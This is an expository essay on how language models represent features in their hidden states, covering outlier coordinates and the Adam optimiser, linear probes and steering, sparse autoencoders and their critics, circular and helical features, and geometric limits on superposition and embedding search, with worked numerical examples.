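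Arbitrary axes would not explain why these large values sit on single coordinates. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, a 2023 Anthropic paper by Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, ruled out normalisation layers and the limited precision of computer arithmetic as causes. It provisionally attributed the pattern to Adam, the training algorithm used for most language models.

Each training step computes a gradient, which shows how to change every parameter to reduce the error. Plain gradient descent moves all parameters in proportion to the gradient. Adam also divides each parameter's step by the typical size of that parameter's recent gradients, which makes the result depend on the axes. If the gradient is (3, 1), Adam's first step moves both parameters by the same amount, along (1, 1). If the axes are first turned by 45 degrees as before, the gradient becomes (1.41, 2.83) and Adam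 again steps along (1, 1). Turned back to the original axes, that step is (1.41, 0), which changes only the first parameter. Plain gradient descent would have moved along (3, 1) in both cases. *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer* makes the same comparison for a whole network by rotating it, training it and rotating it back. Only Adam produces a different model from the one it produces without the rotation.

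Later experiments support the suspicion. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) introduced a version of Adam that rotates the gradients before computing their typical sizes, and the outliers nearly disappeared. *S2D* (2026) cites earlier work in which models trained with Adam developed far more extreme values than models trained with plain gradient descent. Adam is probably not the only cause, since the models with the altered architecture were also trained with it and had much smaller values.

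Deleting an outlier coordinate can severely impair BERT, but QuaRot removes the outliers from Llama 2 without changing its output. It applies a rotation that spreads the large values over many coordinates and loses no information. The model can therefore depend on the information in an outlier without requiring it to be in a single coordinate.

### Negation in BERT's coordinates

*Disentangling Linguistic Features with Dimension-Wise Analysis of Vector Embeddings* (Karwa and Singh, 2025) makes the best case that single coordinates have a meaning. Karwa and Singh built a dataset, LDSP-10, with 1,000 pairs of sentences for each of nine linguistic properties. The two sentences in a pair differ in one respect, as in "The project is successful" and "The project is not successful". The dataset also has a control group of unrelated pairs. Another AI model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote the sentences.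 Karwa and Singh averaged the last hidden states of each sentence into one vector, then scored every coordinate from 0 to 1 by how consistently it differed between the paired sentences.

Of BERT's 768 coordinates, 13 scored at least 0.8 for negation. Coordinate 544 scored 0.9987, and its values tended to be higher in the negated sentences. The highest score for the unrelated pairs was 0.37. For most properties, a simple classifier using fewer than 12 of the top coordinates came within 5% of its accuracy with all 768. For factuality ("The car is red" against "The car could be red"), four were enough. If the axes were completely arbitrary, the differences would probably be spread more evenly.

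Coordinate 544 may respond to words such as "not" more than to the idea of negation, because the negated sentences all contain such a word and the average includes that word's hidden state. The top coordinates for one property can also carry information about another. With only the 25 best coordinates for intensifiers (words like "surprisingly"), a classifier could still tell "the bird" from "a bird" 84% of the time, compared with 94.5% when it had all the coordinates. Karwa and Singh did not test whether changing a coordinate alters how BERT treats a sentence, and they list this as future work.

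Karwa and Singh contrast negation with synonymy, for which they found hardly any informative coordinates. Their method cannot show whether BERT encodes synonymy more diffusely, because it looks for coordinates that rise or fall from the first sentence of a pair to the second, and a pair like "The music was calming" and "The music was soothing" has no natural order. They acknowledge this problem.

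Even where the method worked well, the classifier usually needed several coordinates. It took a weighted sum of them, so it measured position along a direction.

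## How directions encode concepts

Most research on the contents of hidden states assumes that models generally store features as directions, as BERT seems to do with negation. A feature is a property of the text that a model represents, such as "is French" or "mentions a cat". This assumption is called the linear representation hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted two new papers using the term in 2022 and 447 in 2025.

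Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate two claims that often share this name. One is that the hidden state h is a sum of feature directions a, each multiplied by a number z for how strongly the feature is present:

h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ

The other is that a dot product with a suitable vector b recovers each of these strengths, at least approximately. For feature 1, this means

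b₁ · h ≈ z₁

Garg and colleagues call a the feature's representation vector and b its probe vector. The two need not point the same way.

### Two features in two coordinates

Suppose a model has only two coordinates. It represents "mentions a cat" by the vector (1, 0) and "is happy" by (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart. A text that mentions a cat with strength 3 and is happy with strength 2 has the hidden state

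3 × (1, 0) + 2 × (1, 1) = (5, 2)

Taking the dot product with the cat feature's own representation vector gives the wrong value for that feature, because the happy feature also points partly in that direction.

| Vector used to read (5, 2) | Products added up | Result | Correct strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat's representation vector (1, 0) | (5 × 1) + (2 × 0) | 5 | 3 |
| Cat's probe vector (1, −1) | (5 × 1) + (2 × −1) | 3 | 3 |
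| Happy's probe vector (0, 1) | (5 × 0) + (2 × 1) | 2 | 2 |

The cat probe is perpendicular to the happy direction: (1 × 1) + (−1 × 1) = 0. The reading for "cat" therefore stays the same no matter how happy the text is. The representation vectors do not have to be perpendicular to each other, as long as each probe is perpendicular to the other features' representation vectors.

The readings are no longer exact if we add a third feature, say "is a question" at (0, 1). The cat probe's reading now falls by 1 for every unit of "is a question", and no set of three probes would be exact for every mixture of the three features. When there are more features than coordinates, the readings can only be approximate, and they are good only if few features are present at once.

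### King, man, woman, queen

The idea of meaningful directions is older than the transformer. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues reported that in the word vectors of an earlier kind of language model, the step from "man" to "woman" was about the same as the step from "king" to "queen". The famous version is a sum:

king − man + woman ≈ queen

To test it, a program computes the left-hand side coordinate by coordinate and searches the vocabulary for the vector with the highest cosine similarity to the result. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, so it is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. The usual test first removes the three input words from the candidates, a step that popular accounts tend to leave out. An example with invented vectors shows why this step matters. The left-hand side is (6, 1) − (1, 2) +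 (1, 3) = (6, 2).

| Word | Vector | Cosine similarity to the sum |
|---|---|---|
| king | (6, 1) | 0.988 |
| queen | (5, 3) | 0.976 |
| man | (1, 2) | 0.707 |
| woman | (1, 3) | 0.600 |

The vector from "man" to "woman" is short, so adding it to the vector for "king" gives a point whose nearest word is still "king". The program returns "queen" only after excluding "king" from the results.

Even with this help, the results depend on the test and the kind of relation. Lee and colleagues report that GloVe, a set of word vectors from 2014, got 75% of analogies right on one set of questions and less than 30% on a larger one. They also describe work on two language models, GPT-J and OLMo 7B, in which a linear formula mapped the subject of a relation to its object when the two often appeared together in the training text, as a country and its capital do. The formula failed for rarer pairs, such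 as a company and its chief executive. Earlier research had found that models can learn both kinds of relation well, so a fact can be in a model's parameters without showing up as a simple relation between vectors.

Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, tried the king sum on the embedding table of a decoder model, the kind of transformer that generates text. After Guha excluded all tokens containing "king", "woman" or "women", the 40 tokens nearest to the result included "queen" and "girl", but "queen" was not the nearest.

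Forty tokens are a tiny part of a vocabulary of tens of thousands, so this is far better than chance. Guha counts it as support for the hypothesis and attributes the missed first place to the imprecision of vector arithmetic. But I would expect "queen" to be fairly close to "king" anyway, and "girl" to "woman", because the words occur in similar texts.

 

The better test of the step from "man" to "woman" is whether adding it to "king" moves "queen" up the list of nearest neighbours.

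### Reading a feature and changing it

To train a linear probe, researchers collect hidden states from texts with and without some property, then fit a probe vector whose dot product with those states best separates the two groups. A probe this simple is less likely to learn the task on its own.

Lee and colleagues recount an early test on a small transformer trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Linear probes for the colour of the pieces, black or white, were right only 62% to 75% of the time. Probes for whether a piece was "mine" or "yours", relative to the player to move, reached 99% in one of the middle layers. The information was there, but the first probes were trained on the wrong feature, so a failed probe is weak evidence that information is missing.

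The Othello model is also an example of hidden states containing information that the input doesn't state. The model received only moves, yet its hidden states encoded the board position. But anyone who knows the rules can work out that position from the moves.

A successful probe shows that information is present, but the model may not use it. In the two-coordinate example, a probe using (1, −1) recovers the cat feature even if no later matrix in the model reads along that vector.

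Researchers use steering to test whether a direction affects the output. They add a multiple of a vector to the hidden state while the model is running and let the remaining layers continue from there. Adding 4 × (1, 1) to the hidden state (5, 2) gives (9, 6), which raises the happy probe's reading from 2 to 6 and leaves the cat probe's reading at 3. Adding the happy probe vector instead, 4 × (0, 1), gives (5, 6). This also raises the happy reading to 6, but it lowers the cat reading to −1. The best vector for reading a feature can therefore be a poor choice for steering.

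Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that researchers confuse these two kinds of vector because both are lists of d numbers. Rescaling a coordinate changes the two in opposite ways, as it does with word2vec's word and context vectors. If coordinate 1 doubles in the cat direction, it halves in the cat probe.

Yao and colleagues' main example is a study of refusal by Arditi and colleagues, who computed a vector as the difference between two averages of hidden states. Arditi and colleagues tried both adding this vector to hidden states and removing the hidden states' component along it. Both worked, and they took both results as evidence for a single refusal direction. Yao and colleagues accept the experiments but point out that the effect of adding a vector depends on its length, while the effect of removing a component depends only on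 the vector's direction, so the two results are not quite about the same object.

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) explains this additive, or linear, structure as a by-product of learning next-token probabilities. In the final step of the toy model from the first section, the logit of "sat" minus the logit of "cat" is the dot product of the last hidden state with the difference between their unembedding columns, (−1, −1, 3). Adding (0, 0, 1) to the hidden state raises this logit difference by 3, whatever the text was, and so multiplies the odds of "sat" against "cat" by e³, or about 20. If something in a text should shift the odds by the same factor in many contexts, a model can achieve this by adding the same vector in all of them.

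This explanation is strongest for the last layer, just before the unembedding matrix, but experiments tend to find the clearest linear features in the middle of the model. In one broad study of properties such as persuasion, pessimism and refusal, both probing and steering worked best at layer 15 of 28. Lee and colleagues list this mismatch as an open problem.

### Lists of features from sparse autoencoders

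Probing and steering usually start from a property that a researcher has already thought of, but a sparse autoencoder produces a list of candidate directions without being given a property. Researchers train this separate network on the hidden states of an already trained language model. Its encoder computes a score for each direction in a long list and sets nearly all the scores to zero. Its decoder multiplies the remaining directions by their scores and adds them up. Training adjusts both parts so that the sum comes close to the original hidden state.

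The lists contain many more directions than the hidden states have dimensions. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used lists of 73,728 directions for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model whose hidden states have 2,304 dimensions. Between 80 and 320 of those directions were active at a time.

The directions have no names, so researchers label each one by collecting the texts on which it scores highest and usually asking another language model what these have in common. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of such labels, such as "Arabic text", "Meningitis symptoms" and "Everything's bigger in Texas". A feature for the Byzantine Empire is active on English, French and Spanish sentences, so it responds to more than one spelling. Lists trained on speeches in the US Congress include a feature for criticism of congressional inaction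 and one for people named Katie or Kathryn.

In 2024, Anthropic used a sparse autoencoder to extract millions of features from its model Claude 3 Sonnet. The best known responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. When Anthropic's researchers increased its strength, the model's output turned towards the bridge, and they could make a chatbot that brought the bridge into every response. This steering confirmed that the direction found by the autoencoder affected the output. Most other directions found this way have had no comparable public demonstration.

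### The case against sparse autoencoders, and the replies

In 2025, two large comparisons found that simpler methods matched or beat sparse autoencoders. Kantamneni and colleagues tested classifiers on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers that used sparse autoencoder features did not outperform those that used the hidden states of Gemma 2 9B directly. Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts and found four simple methods that detected them better than the sparse autoencoder did. Prompting the model to include a concept, or training it further on examples, also steered it more effectively. After these results, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

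Peng, Movva and colleagues reply that all of these tasks begin with a known concept. A sparse autoencoder is bound to be at a disadvantage on such tasks because its reconstruction loses some of the information in the hidden state. They argue that sparse autoencoders are more useful when the researcher does not know which concept to look for, such as when asking which properties of a headline predict how many people click on it.

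This is a reasonable defence of the method as a search tool, but it assumes that the entries on the list are worth searching. Korznikov and colleagues tested that assumption in two ways. First, they made artificial hidden states with 100 coordinates each from a set of 3,200 known features, with about 20 features active at a time. Some features were common and most were rare, as in real text. Four designs of sparse autoencoder each reproduced about 71% of the variation in the vectors, which would normally count as fairly good. However, three of the designs found only 7% to 9% of the true features, almost all common ones, while the fourth found 43%.

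The second test used real hidden states, where nobody knows the true features. Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary sparse autoencoders with versions in which part of the network stayed random or close to random, and found similar scores.

| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of the hidden states | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well labels fit the features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
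| Detecting concepts with few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted edits | 0.72 | 0.73 |

One of the partly random versions could still learn a lot, because its directions could move during training as long as they kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their starting points. A vector of length 1 can meet this condition and still have a component of 0.6 along a newly learned direction, whereas two random directions in 2,304 coordinates typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.02. In the other versions, either the directions or the encoder's vectors stayed fixed, and these versions also remained competitive. Good scores and plausible labels are therefore not enough to show that a sparse autoencoder has found the features a model uses.

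Critics also complain that the lists are unstable. Two sparse autoencoders that differ only in their random starting values can learn different features, and a broad feature in a short list may split into narrow ones in a longer list. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) offer an explanation in which stable features still exist. They prove that if hidden states are sums of a few features, a sparse autoencoder with a limited list should recover the most common features first, and a longer list should keep these and add rarer ones.

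The tests used two text embedding models and lists of 512 to 131,072 directions. About 70% of the features in lists of roughly 4,000 reappeared in every longer list. Sparse autoencoders trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their features, compared with at most 15% for an older method. Some broad features disappeared as the list grew, then came back when it grew further.

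So much overlap would be surprising if the features were accidents of training. But the theory requires a sparse autoencoder to come close to the best possible reconstruction, and the ones in the artificial test did not. The experiments also used text embeddings rather than a chatbot's hidden states. For now, it seems fair to treat the features a sparse autoencoder finds as suggestions, some of them good, that need a separate test such as steering.

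### Weekdays on a circle

The hypothesis has a strong version, in which all features are directions, and a weak version, in which some are. Lee and colleagues complain that the weak version is almost impossible to refute, because its defenders can dismiss any counterexample as a feature it doesn't cover. The strong version has clear counterexamples. Engels and colleagues found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in a circle, and the months of the year in another.

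An idealised circle of weekdays, with 51.4 degrees between neighbours, takes two coordinates:

| Day | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Tuesday | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | −0.90 | −0.43 |
| Saturday | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Sunday | 0.62 | −0.78 |

A probe along the first coordinate gives Tuesday and Sunday the same value. A probe along another line might separate them, but on any line the week runs to one end and back again instead of forming a loop. Unlike in the king example, no fixed vector can be added to every day to get the next one. The step from Monday to Tuesday is (−0.38, 0.78), and the step from Sunday to Monday is (0.38, 0.78). A rotation by 51.4 degrees always moves one day to the next, so two rotations take Saturday to Monday.

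*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* reports that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use their circles to answer questions that require adding days or months. Yao and colleagues point out that such circles are compatible with a broader idea of linearity, since each lies in a flat plane and two probes together can read a position in that plane. The circles do rule out the idea that every feature has a single direction.

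Researchers still disagree about the shape that weekdays form in language models. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) challenges the claim that Llama 3.1 8B represents them in a circle, using 6,720 prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." Prompts that leave the day uncertain are a useful test because a path along the circle from Monday to Thursday passes through Tuesday and Wednesday, while simple mixtures of Monday and Thursday lie on a straight line through the circle's interior.

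### Numbers, line lengths and other curves

Models encode numbers in a more complicated shape. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) summarises work by Kantamneni and Tegmark, who found that three mid-sized models place whole numbers on a generalised helix, a curve that advances steadily while going round several circles at once. The circles have periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The numbers 37, 47 and 57 are in the same place on the circle with period 10, so a number's position there gives its last digit. The circle with period 2 separates odd from even numbers. Replacing parts of the hidden states confirmed that the models use the helix for addition and subtraction.

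Claude 3.5 Haiku uses a curve to decide when to start a new line in text with a fixed line width. According to *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), its hidden states represent the number of characters so far in the line as a position on a rippling curve. A single number gives the position, but the curve bends through several dimensions. The model then twists such curves to estimate how much room is left on the line. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) found a similar curve in Llama 3.1 8B. An ideal helix fitted it with an R² of 0.69, where 1 would be a perfect fit. Training the model on the line-breaking task raised the R² only slightly, to 0.73.

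Steering can follow a curve too. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) gradually moved hidden states between points such as the average hidden states for "Wednesday" and another day. Similar movements made the output change smoothly and predictably on tasks such as naming colours or describing temperatures.

Curves complicate the idea that a hidden state is a sum of separate features. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) tried to predict the hidden states for different pairs of mean and spread by combining a curve for each property. The predictions did not match the real hidden states, possibly because the two properties interact. Curves also make the lists from sparse autoencoders harder to interpret. For example, Peng, Movva and colleagues give the label "Two-digit numbers in the 10-20 range" to what could be a separate feature or just a short stretch of a number curve. *When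 Models Manipulate Manifolds* treats the two descriptions as sometimes equivalent.

*Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* describes a theory by Modell and colleagues, who showed that if a model represents a concept continuously and gives each value its own position, the representation must have the same basic shape as the concept. Weekdays repeat, for example, so their representation forms a loop. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* traces such curves to regularities in the training data.

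### What the decoded features are about

The features researchers have decoded so far are properties of text and of the world that text describes. Properties of text include its language, its sentiment, whether a noun is plural, and how many characters are on the line. For the world, *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) cites linear representations of space and time, and the survey by Lee and colleagues lists the latitude and longitude of places, the release dates of books, and a spiral for the periodic table. A model's vectors can thus contain a rough map of the world, but the places on it are ones that people have already written about.

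Even the "unknown" concepts that sparse autoencoders can discover are mostly familiar. Peng, Movva and colleagues call a concept unknown if the researcher could not have specified it in advance as the answer to a question. Their example is surprise, which everyone understands, though a researcher may not have known that it predicts clicks on headlines.

These methods favour features that people can name, which biases the evidence. A probe needs labelled examples. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels, but its features become findings only after a person or a language model has described what the texts that activate them have in common, and a feature with no obvious description is easy to set aside. Even the fully trained sparse autoencoders in the test by Korznikov and colleagues left about 15% of the variation in the hidden states unexplained. Some of that unexplained variation, and some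 of the unlabelled directions, could represent regularities that nobody has a word for.

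## How much a space of a given width can hold

Sparse autoencoders produce lists of features much longer than the hidden states they describe, which suggests that a model stores more features than it has coordinates. Researchers call this superposition. A space with 12,288 coordinates has room for at most 12,288 directions that are all exactly perpendicular to each other, but it has room for trillions that are nearly perpendicular. So people who say that high-dimensional spaces are very roomy are right about the geometry.

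### Interference

The price of superposition is interference, which means that the presence of one feature changes the readings of others. Suppose that every representation vector has length 1 and that the model uses the same vector as the feature's probe. The overlap of two features is then the dot product of their vectors, and the reading for feature 1 is

a₁ · h = z₁ + z₂(a₁ · a₂) + z₃(a₁ · a₃) + …

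If "mentions a cat" overlaps by 0.1 with each of five other features, a text that has all five at strength 1 but doesn't mention a cat gives a cat reading of 5 × 0.1 = 0.5, halfway between "no cat" and "cat".

A feature that is absent from the text has strength 0, so it adds nothing to the sum. The model could store a billion more features without changing the cat reading for this text, as long as none of them is active. Interference therefore depends mainly on how many features are active at once, and much less on how many the model has stored.

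### Counting nearly perpendicular directions

The usual way to count nearly perpendicular directions is to draw them at random. A coin toss sets each of a vector's d coordinates to +1/√d or −1/√d, so the vector has length 1. The overlap of two such vectors is the number of coordinates where their signs agree, minus the number where they disagree, divided by d. With 12,288 coordinates, an overlap above 0.1 requires the signs to agree in more than 55% of places. This is as unlikely as getting more than 55% heads in 12,288 tosses, which practically never happens.

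A standard result called Hoeffding's inequality puts a limit on the chance. For any one pair, the probability that the overlap exceeds t in either direction is at most

2e^(−dt²/2)

For d = 12,288 and t = 0.1, this is less than 1 in 10²⁶. A set of m vectors has fewer than m²/2 pairs, so the probability that any pair at all overlaps too much is less than m² × e^(−dt²/2). If that number is below 1, some draw must contain no bad pair, and so a suitable set of m directions exists. Solving for m gives

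m < e^(dt²/4)

| Width (d) | Largest overlap allowed (t) | Smallest angle between directions | Directions guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12,288 | 0.1 | 84.3° | about 2 × 10¹³ (22 trillion) |
| 4,096 | 0.1 | 84.3° | about 28,000 |
| 12,288 | 0.05 | 87.1° | about 2,200 |

Tripling the width from 4,096 to 12,288 multiplies the count by almost 800 million, but halving the permitted overlap more than cancels the gain. The count in the last row is lower than 12,288, the number of coordinate axes, which do not overlap at all.

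This is possible because the formula gives a guarantee based on random vectors, and a careful arrangement can do much better. For example, the rotation in QuaRot turns each axis into a direction whose coordinates are all +1/√d or −1/√d. With d = 12,288, the original and rotated axes together make 24,576 directions, and no two overlap by more than 1/√d, or about 0.009.

### Why only a few features can be active together

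Garg and colleagues calculated how wide a hidden state must be if there are m features and at most k of them are active in any one text. They require each feature's reading to be within a fixed error of its true strength, for every possible combination of k features.

If no overlap exceeds t and no strength exceeds 1, then k active features can shift a reading by at most k × t. For a threshold to separate present from absent features, this shift must stay below 0.5, so the overlaps must stay below 0.5/k. Substituting 0.5/k for t in the formula for random vectors shows how quickly the number of directions falls as k grows.

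| Features active at once (k) | Overlap allowed | Directions guaranteed at d = 12,288 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.100 | 22 trillion |
| 6 | 0.083 | 1.8 billion |
| 7 | 0.071 | 6.4 million |
| 8 | 0.0625 | 163,000 |
| 10 | 0.050 | 2,200 |

The same reasoning, solved for the width, shows that d of order k² log m is enough for linear reading, which means reading each feature with a single dot product. Storing a thousand times as many features adds only a constant to log m, but doubling the number of active features, k, quadruples this width.

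Garg and colleagues also prove that no choice of directions can do much better than this. Linear reading needs d of order at least (k²/log k) × log(m/k), even if the probes differ from the representation vectors. The proof shows that if d is too small, every large enough group of features contains a pair that interferes noticeably. A theorem about networks of such pairs then implies that some feature has at least 2k others that disturb its reading. At least half of these shift the reading in the same direction, and a text containing k of them makes it wrong by more than the permitted error. For features that are simply present or absent, the limit still holds if a threshold or a standard activation function is added after the dot product.

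Non-linear decoding needs a width of only about k log(m/k). Such a decoder looks for a small set of features that together explain the hidden state, rather than measuring each feature separately. With a million stored features, going from 10 active features to 100 multiplies this width by 8 and k² log m by 100.

In the two-coordinate example from the previous section, the features were "mentions a cat" at (1, 0), "is happy" at (1, 1) and "is a question" at (0, 1). A text that is only a question, with strength 3, has the hidden state (0, 3), and the cat probe (1, −1) gives −3 instead of 0. A non-linear decoder can compare the feature combinations that produce this state and choose the one with the smallest total strength, ignoring signs. "Question 3" has a total of 3, while "happy 3, cat −3" has a total of 6, so the decoder gets the right answer. But it fails on a question about a cat in which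 both features have strength 2. Their sum is (2, 2), which is also the hidden state of a text that is only happy, with strength 2. No decoder can distinguish these two texts using only the hidden state.

The k² requirement covers the worst case, in which all the active features push a reading the same way. In most texts, some push it up and others push it down. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, shows that if the feature directions are random, d of order k log m is enough for linear reading to succeed with high probability on a given text. With a million features, 12,288 coordinates, no other noise and a 1% chance of failure, Vompa's formula allows about 80 active features with every reading off by less than 0.5, compared with seven under the worst-case guarantee.

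Real features do not occur at random. Vompa points out that "Christmas" and "December" often appear together and can have similar directions. When they do, the interference helps the model read both. An unusual combination, such as Christmas in July, is a harder test.

Actual hidden states may be more crowded than these formulas allow. The sparse autoencoders that Korznikov and colleagues trained on Gemma 2 2B, which has 2,304 coordinates, used 80 to 320 features at a time. With that many coordinates, Vompa's formula guarantees accurate readings for only about 17. This may be because many of the active features are weak, because the directions are better arranged than random ones, or because the model can work despite inaccurate readings of features it isn't using at that moment.

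### Estimates for real models

How many directions a real model has room for depends on how much those directions can overlap. Guha estimates this limit from the embedding table by computing the cosine similarity of every pair of token embeddings and taking the mean plus two standard deviations as the threshold. The idea is that most pairs of tokens are unrelated and have similarities near zero, while related pairs, such as "cat" and "cats", form a tail above the threshold.

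The models Guha examined fall into two classes. In the first class, the threshold is above 0.2, and the average similarity is often far from zero, so the embeddings are not close to perpendicular. Nearly all of these models use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. The class also includes OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, and Guha gives no capacity estimate for it. In the second, the threshold is below 0.1, and most estimates are between about 10⁵ and 10¹¹ directions.

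For Llama 2 7B, which has 4,096 coordinates, a random-vector formula with its constant fitted to simulations gives about 277 directions at a threshold of 0.0645. Guha rejected this figure because the model's vocabulary alone has 32,000 tokens. He then used gradient descent to push sets of up to 32,000 vectors as far apart as possible and fitted a new formula to the results, which gives about 40 million directions.

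The comparison with the vocabulary is weaker than it looks, because every pair of the 277 directions must stay below the threshold, while the threshold by construction leaves some pairs of the 32,000 tokens above it. Random vectors with 4,096 coordinates have overlaps with a standard deviation of 1/64, so their mean plus two standard deviations is about 0.03 no matter how many vectors there are. Thus 32,000 random vectors would easily pass Guha's test. His optimised vectors still show directly that careful arrangement beats random drawing.

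The figure of 40 million is also a long extrapolation from sets of at most 32,000. A simpler version of Guha's formula, which he says captures the essential structure, gives about 2.2 billion for the same model. He warns that the absolute values are unreliable and recommends using the estimates only to compare models, but those comparisons are strange too.

| Model | Width | Threshold | Estimated directions |
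|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 235B | 4,096 | 0.0487 | 1.8 million |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 0.0554 | 6.4 million |
| Llama 2 7B | 4,096 | 0.0645 | 40 million |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 4,096 | 0.0702 | 133 million |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8,192 | 0.0441 | 44 million |
| Llama 2 70B | 8,192 | 0.0996 | 8 × 10¹⁵ |

Among the four models with 4,096 coordinates, the largest has the lowest estimated number of available directions. Llama 2 70B has room for almost 200 million times as many directions as its more capable successor, Llama 3.1 70B. Guha treats Llama 2 70B as an exception, but even without it, the number of directions is a poor indicator of what a model knows.

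### Room and content

Guha says his figures describe what is geometrically possible rather than what a model uses. People who make the popular claim overlook this distinction. The 22 trillion nearly perpendicular directions in a space as wide as GPT-3's all existed before training, when the model could not answer a trivia question. One of them can represent "is French" only if training has set one matrix in the model to add a vector along it when the text is French, and a later matrix to respond to that vector.

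GPT-3 could store separate content for at most a tiny fraction of these directions. Its 175 billion parameters would fill about 14 million vectors of 12,288 numbers each, less than one for every million directions. A model can produce more directions by combining its vectors, but it does not learn separate facts about each one by doing so.

Garg and colleagues note that the next layer can also read a limited amount, because it has only as many linear probes as neurons. In GPT-3, for example, the feed-forward part of each layer computes 49,152 numbers from the hidden state. Garg and colleagues infer that a layer must do more than pick out stored features one by one.

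A hidden state also holds a limited amount of information, about 25 kilobytes in GPT-3, even with trillions of directions. These directions represent possible features rather than stored facts, and specifying which five of 22 trillion features are active takes only about 215 bits, or 27 bytes.

### What extra width does for prediction

Width still affects how well a model predicts text. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) studied this with a toy model adapted from earlier work at Anthropic. The model compresses a list of feature strengths, most of them zero, into a much shorter vector and is trained to reconstruct the list from it. One training setting controls whether the model uses superposition or largely avoids it.

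Without much superposition, the model stored the most frequent features and ignored the others. Its error came mostly from the ignored features, so the benefit of extra width depended on how common those were. With strong superposition, the model represented all the features, and the error came from their overlaps. In a space of width d, the overlaps of a very large set of directions cannot all be smaller than about 1/√d. The error depends on the square of the overlaps, so it falls roughly as 1/d, and doubling the width roughly halves it. The error followed this pattern for a wide range of feature frequencies.

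Liu and colleagues then looked at four families of open models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia) with roughly 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and found that the squared overlaps in the unembedding matrix do fall roughly as 1/d. To the models' prediction errors they fitted

error = C/d^0.91 + remainder

with an uncertainty of 0.04 on the exponent. According to this fit, doubling the width reduces the first term by about 47%. It leaves the remainder unchanged, and part of that remainder is uncertainty in language itself. After "the cat", a writer may continue with "sat" or "slept", and no number of dimensions can settle which.

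An exponent close to 1 matches the toy model's prediction, but wider models also tend to have more layers and parameters, so the fit cannot isolate the effect of width. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the error from limited depth may shrink at a similar rate. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, accepts the measurements as support for a particular interpretation of the output matrix but says they do not show what causes the error in the rest of the network. Liu and colleagues expect depth to matter more above 70 billion parameters, where developers have mostly added layers rather than width.

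Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, later trained the same kind of toy model on 10,000 features, of which 50 were active on average. Although all the features were equally common, narrow models gave substantial vectors to only some of them and left others with no usable direction. As the width grew, more features received vectors, until all of them had one. The width needed for this grows as k log(m/k), which is also the requirement for non-linear decoding. Beyond that width, the error falls roughly as 1/d and grows roughly with the square of the number of active features.

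When some features were more common than others, the common ones were more likely to get a vector. A wider model can therefore have room for rarer properties of its training data and read all of them with less interference. This advantage is limited to representing features that are in the data.

### Limits on search by embedding

In search, the number of dimensions can limit which combinations of results a program can return. Suppose four documents are at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), and the program returns the two with the largest dot products with the query vector. It can return any two neighbouring documents, but never the ones at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) together, because when one scores high, the other scores low. If those are the only two documents about apples, no query vector will find both. With three dimensions, the documents can be placed at the corners of a regular tetrahedron,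 which lets the program return any pair.

*On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) generalises this. If relevant documents must score higher than the others by a fixed gap, the query vectors for different sets of results must be at least a certain distance apart, and only a limited number of such vectors fit on a sphere. With a gap of 0.2, embeddings need at least 12 dimensions for a program to be able to return any pair from a million documents, and at least 6,177 for any set of 1,000 from a billion. The largest embeddings commonly used in research have 4,096.

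These are minimum requirements, so Weller and colleagues also tested what is achievable in practice. They used no text and optimised the query and document vectors directly, adding documents until they could no longer make every pair of documents retrievable. Extrapolating from small spaces, they estimated the limit at 1.7 million documents for 768 dimensions and 250 million for 4,096.

That breaking point is probably not a hard geometric limit. In *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) found that another training objective succeeded in much smaller spaces than the one Weller and colleagues had used. They also prove that a width of order k log(n/k) is both necessary and sufficient to make every set of k out of n documents retrievable with close to the largest possible gap in score between those k and the rest. For small k, going from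 a million documents to a trillion only about doubles the required width. If no minimum gap is required, five dimensions are enough to retrieve every pair from any number of documents, but the gaps become so small that the slightest change to a document could spoil the result.

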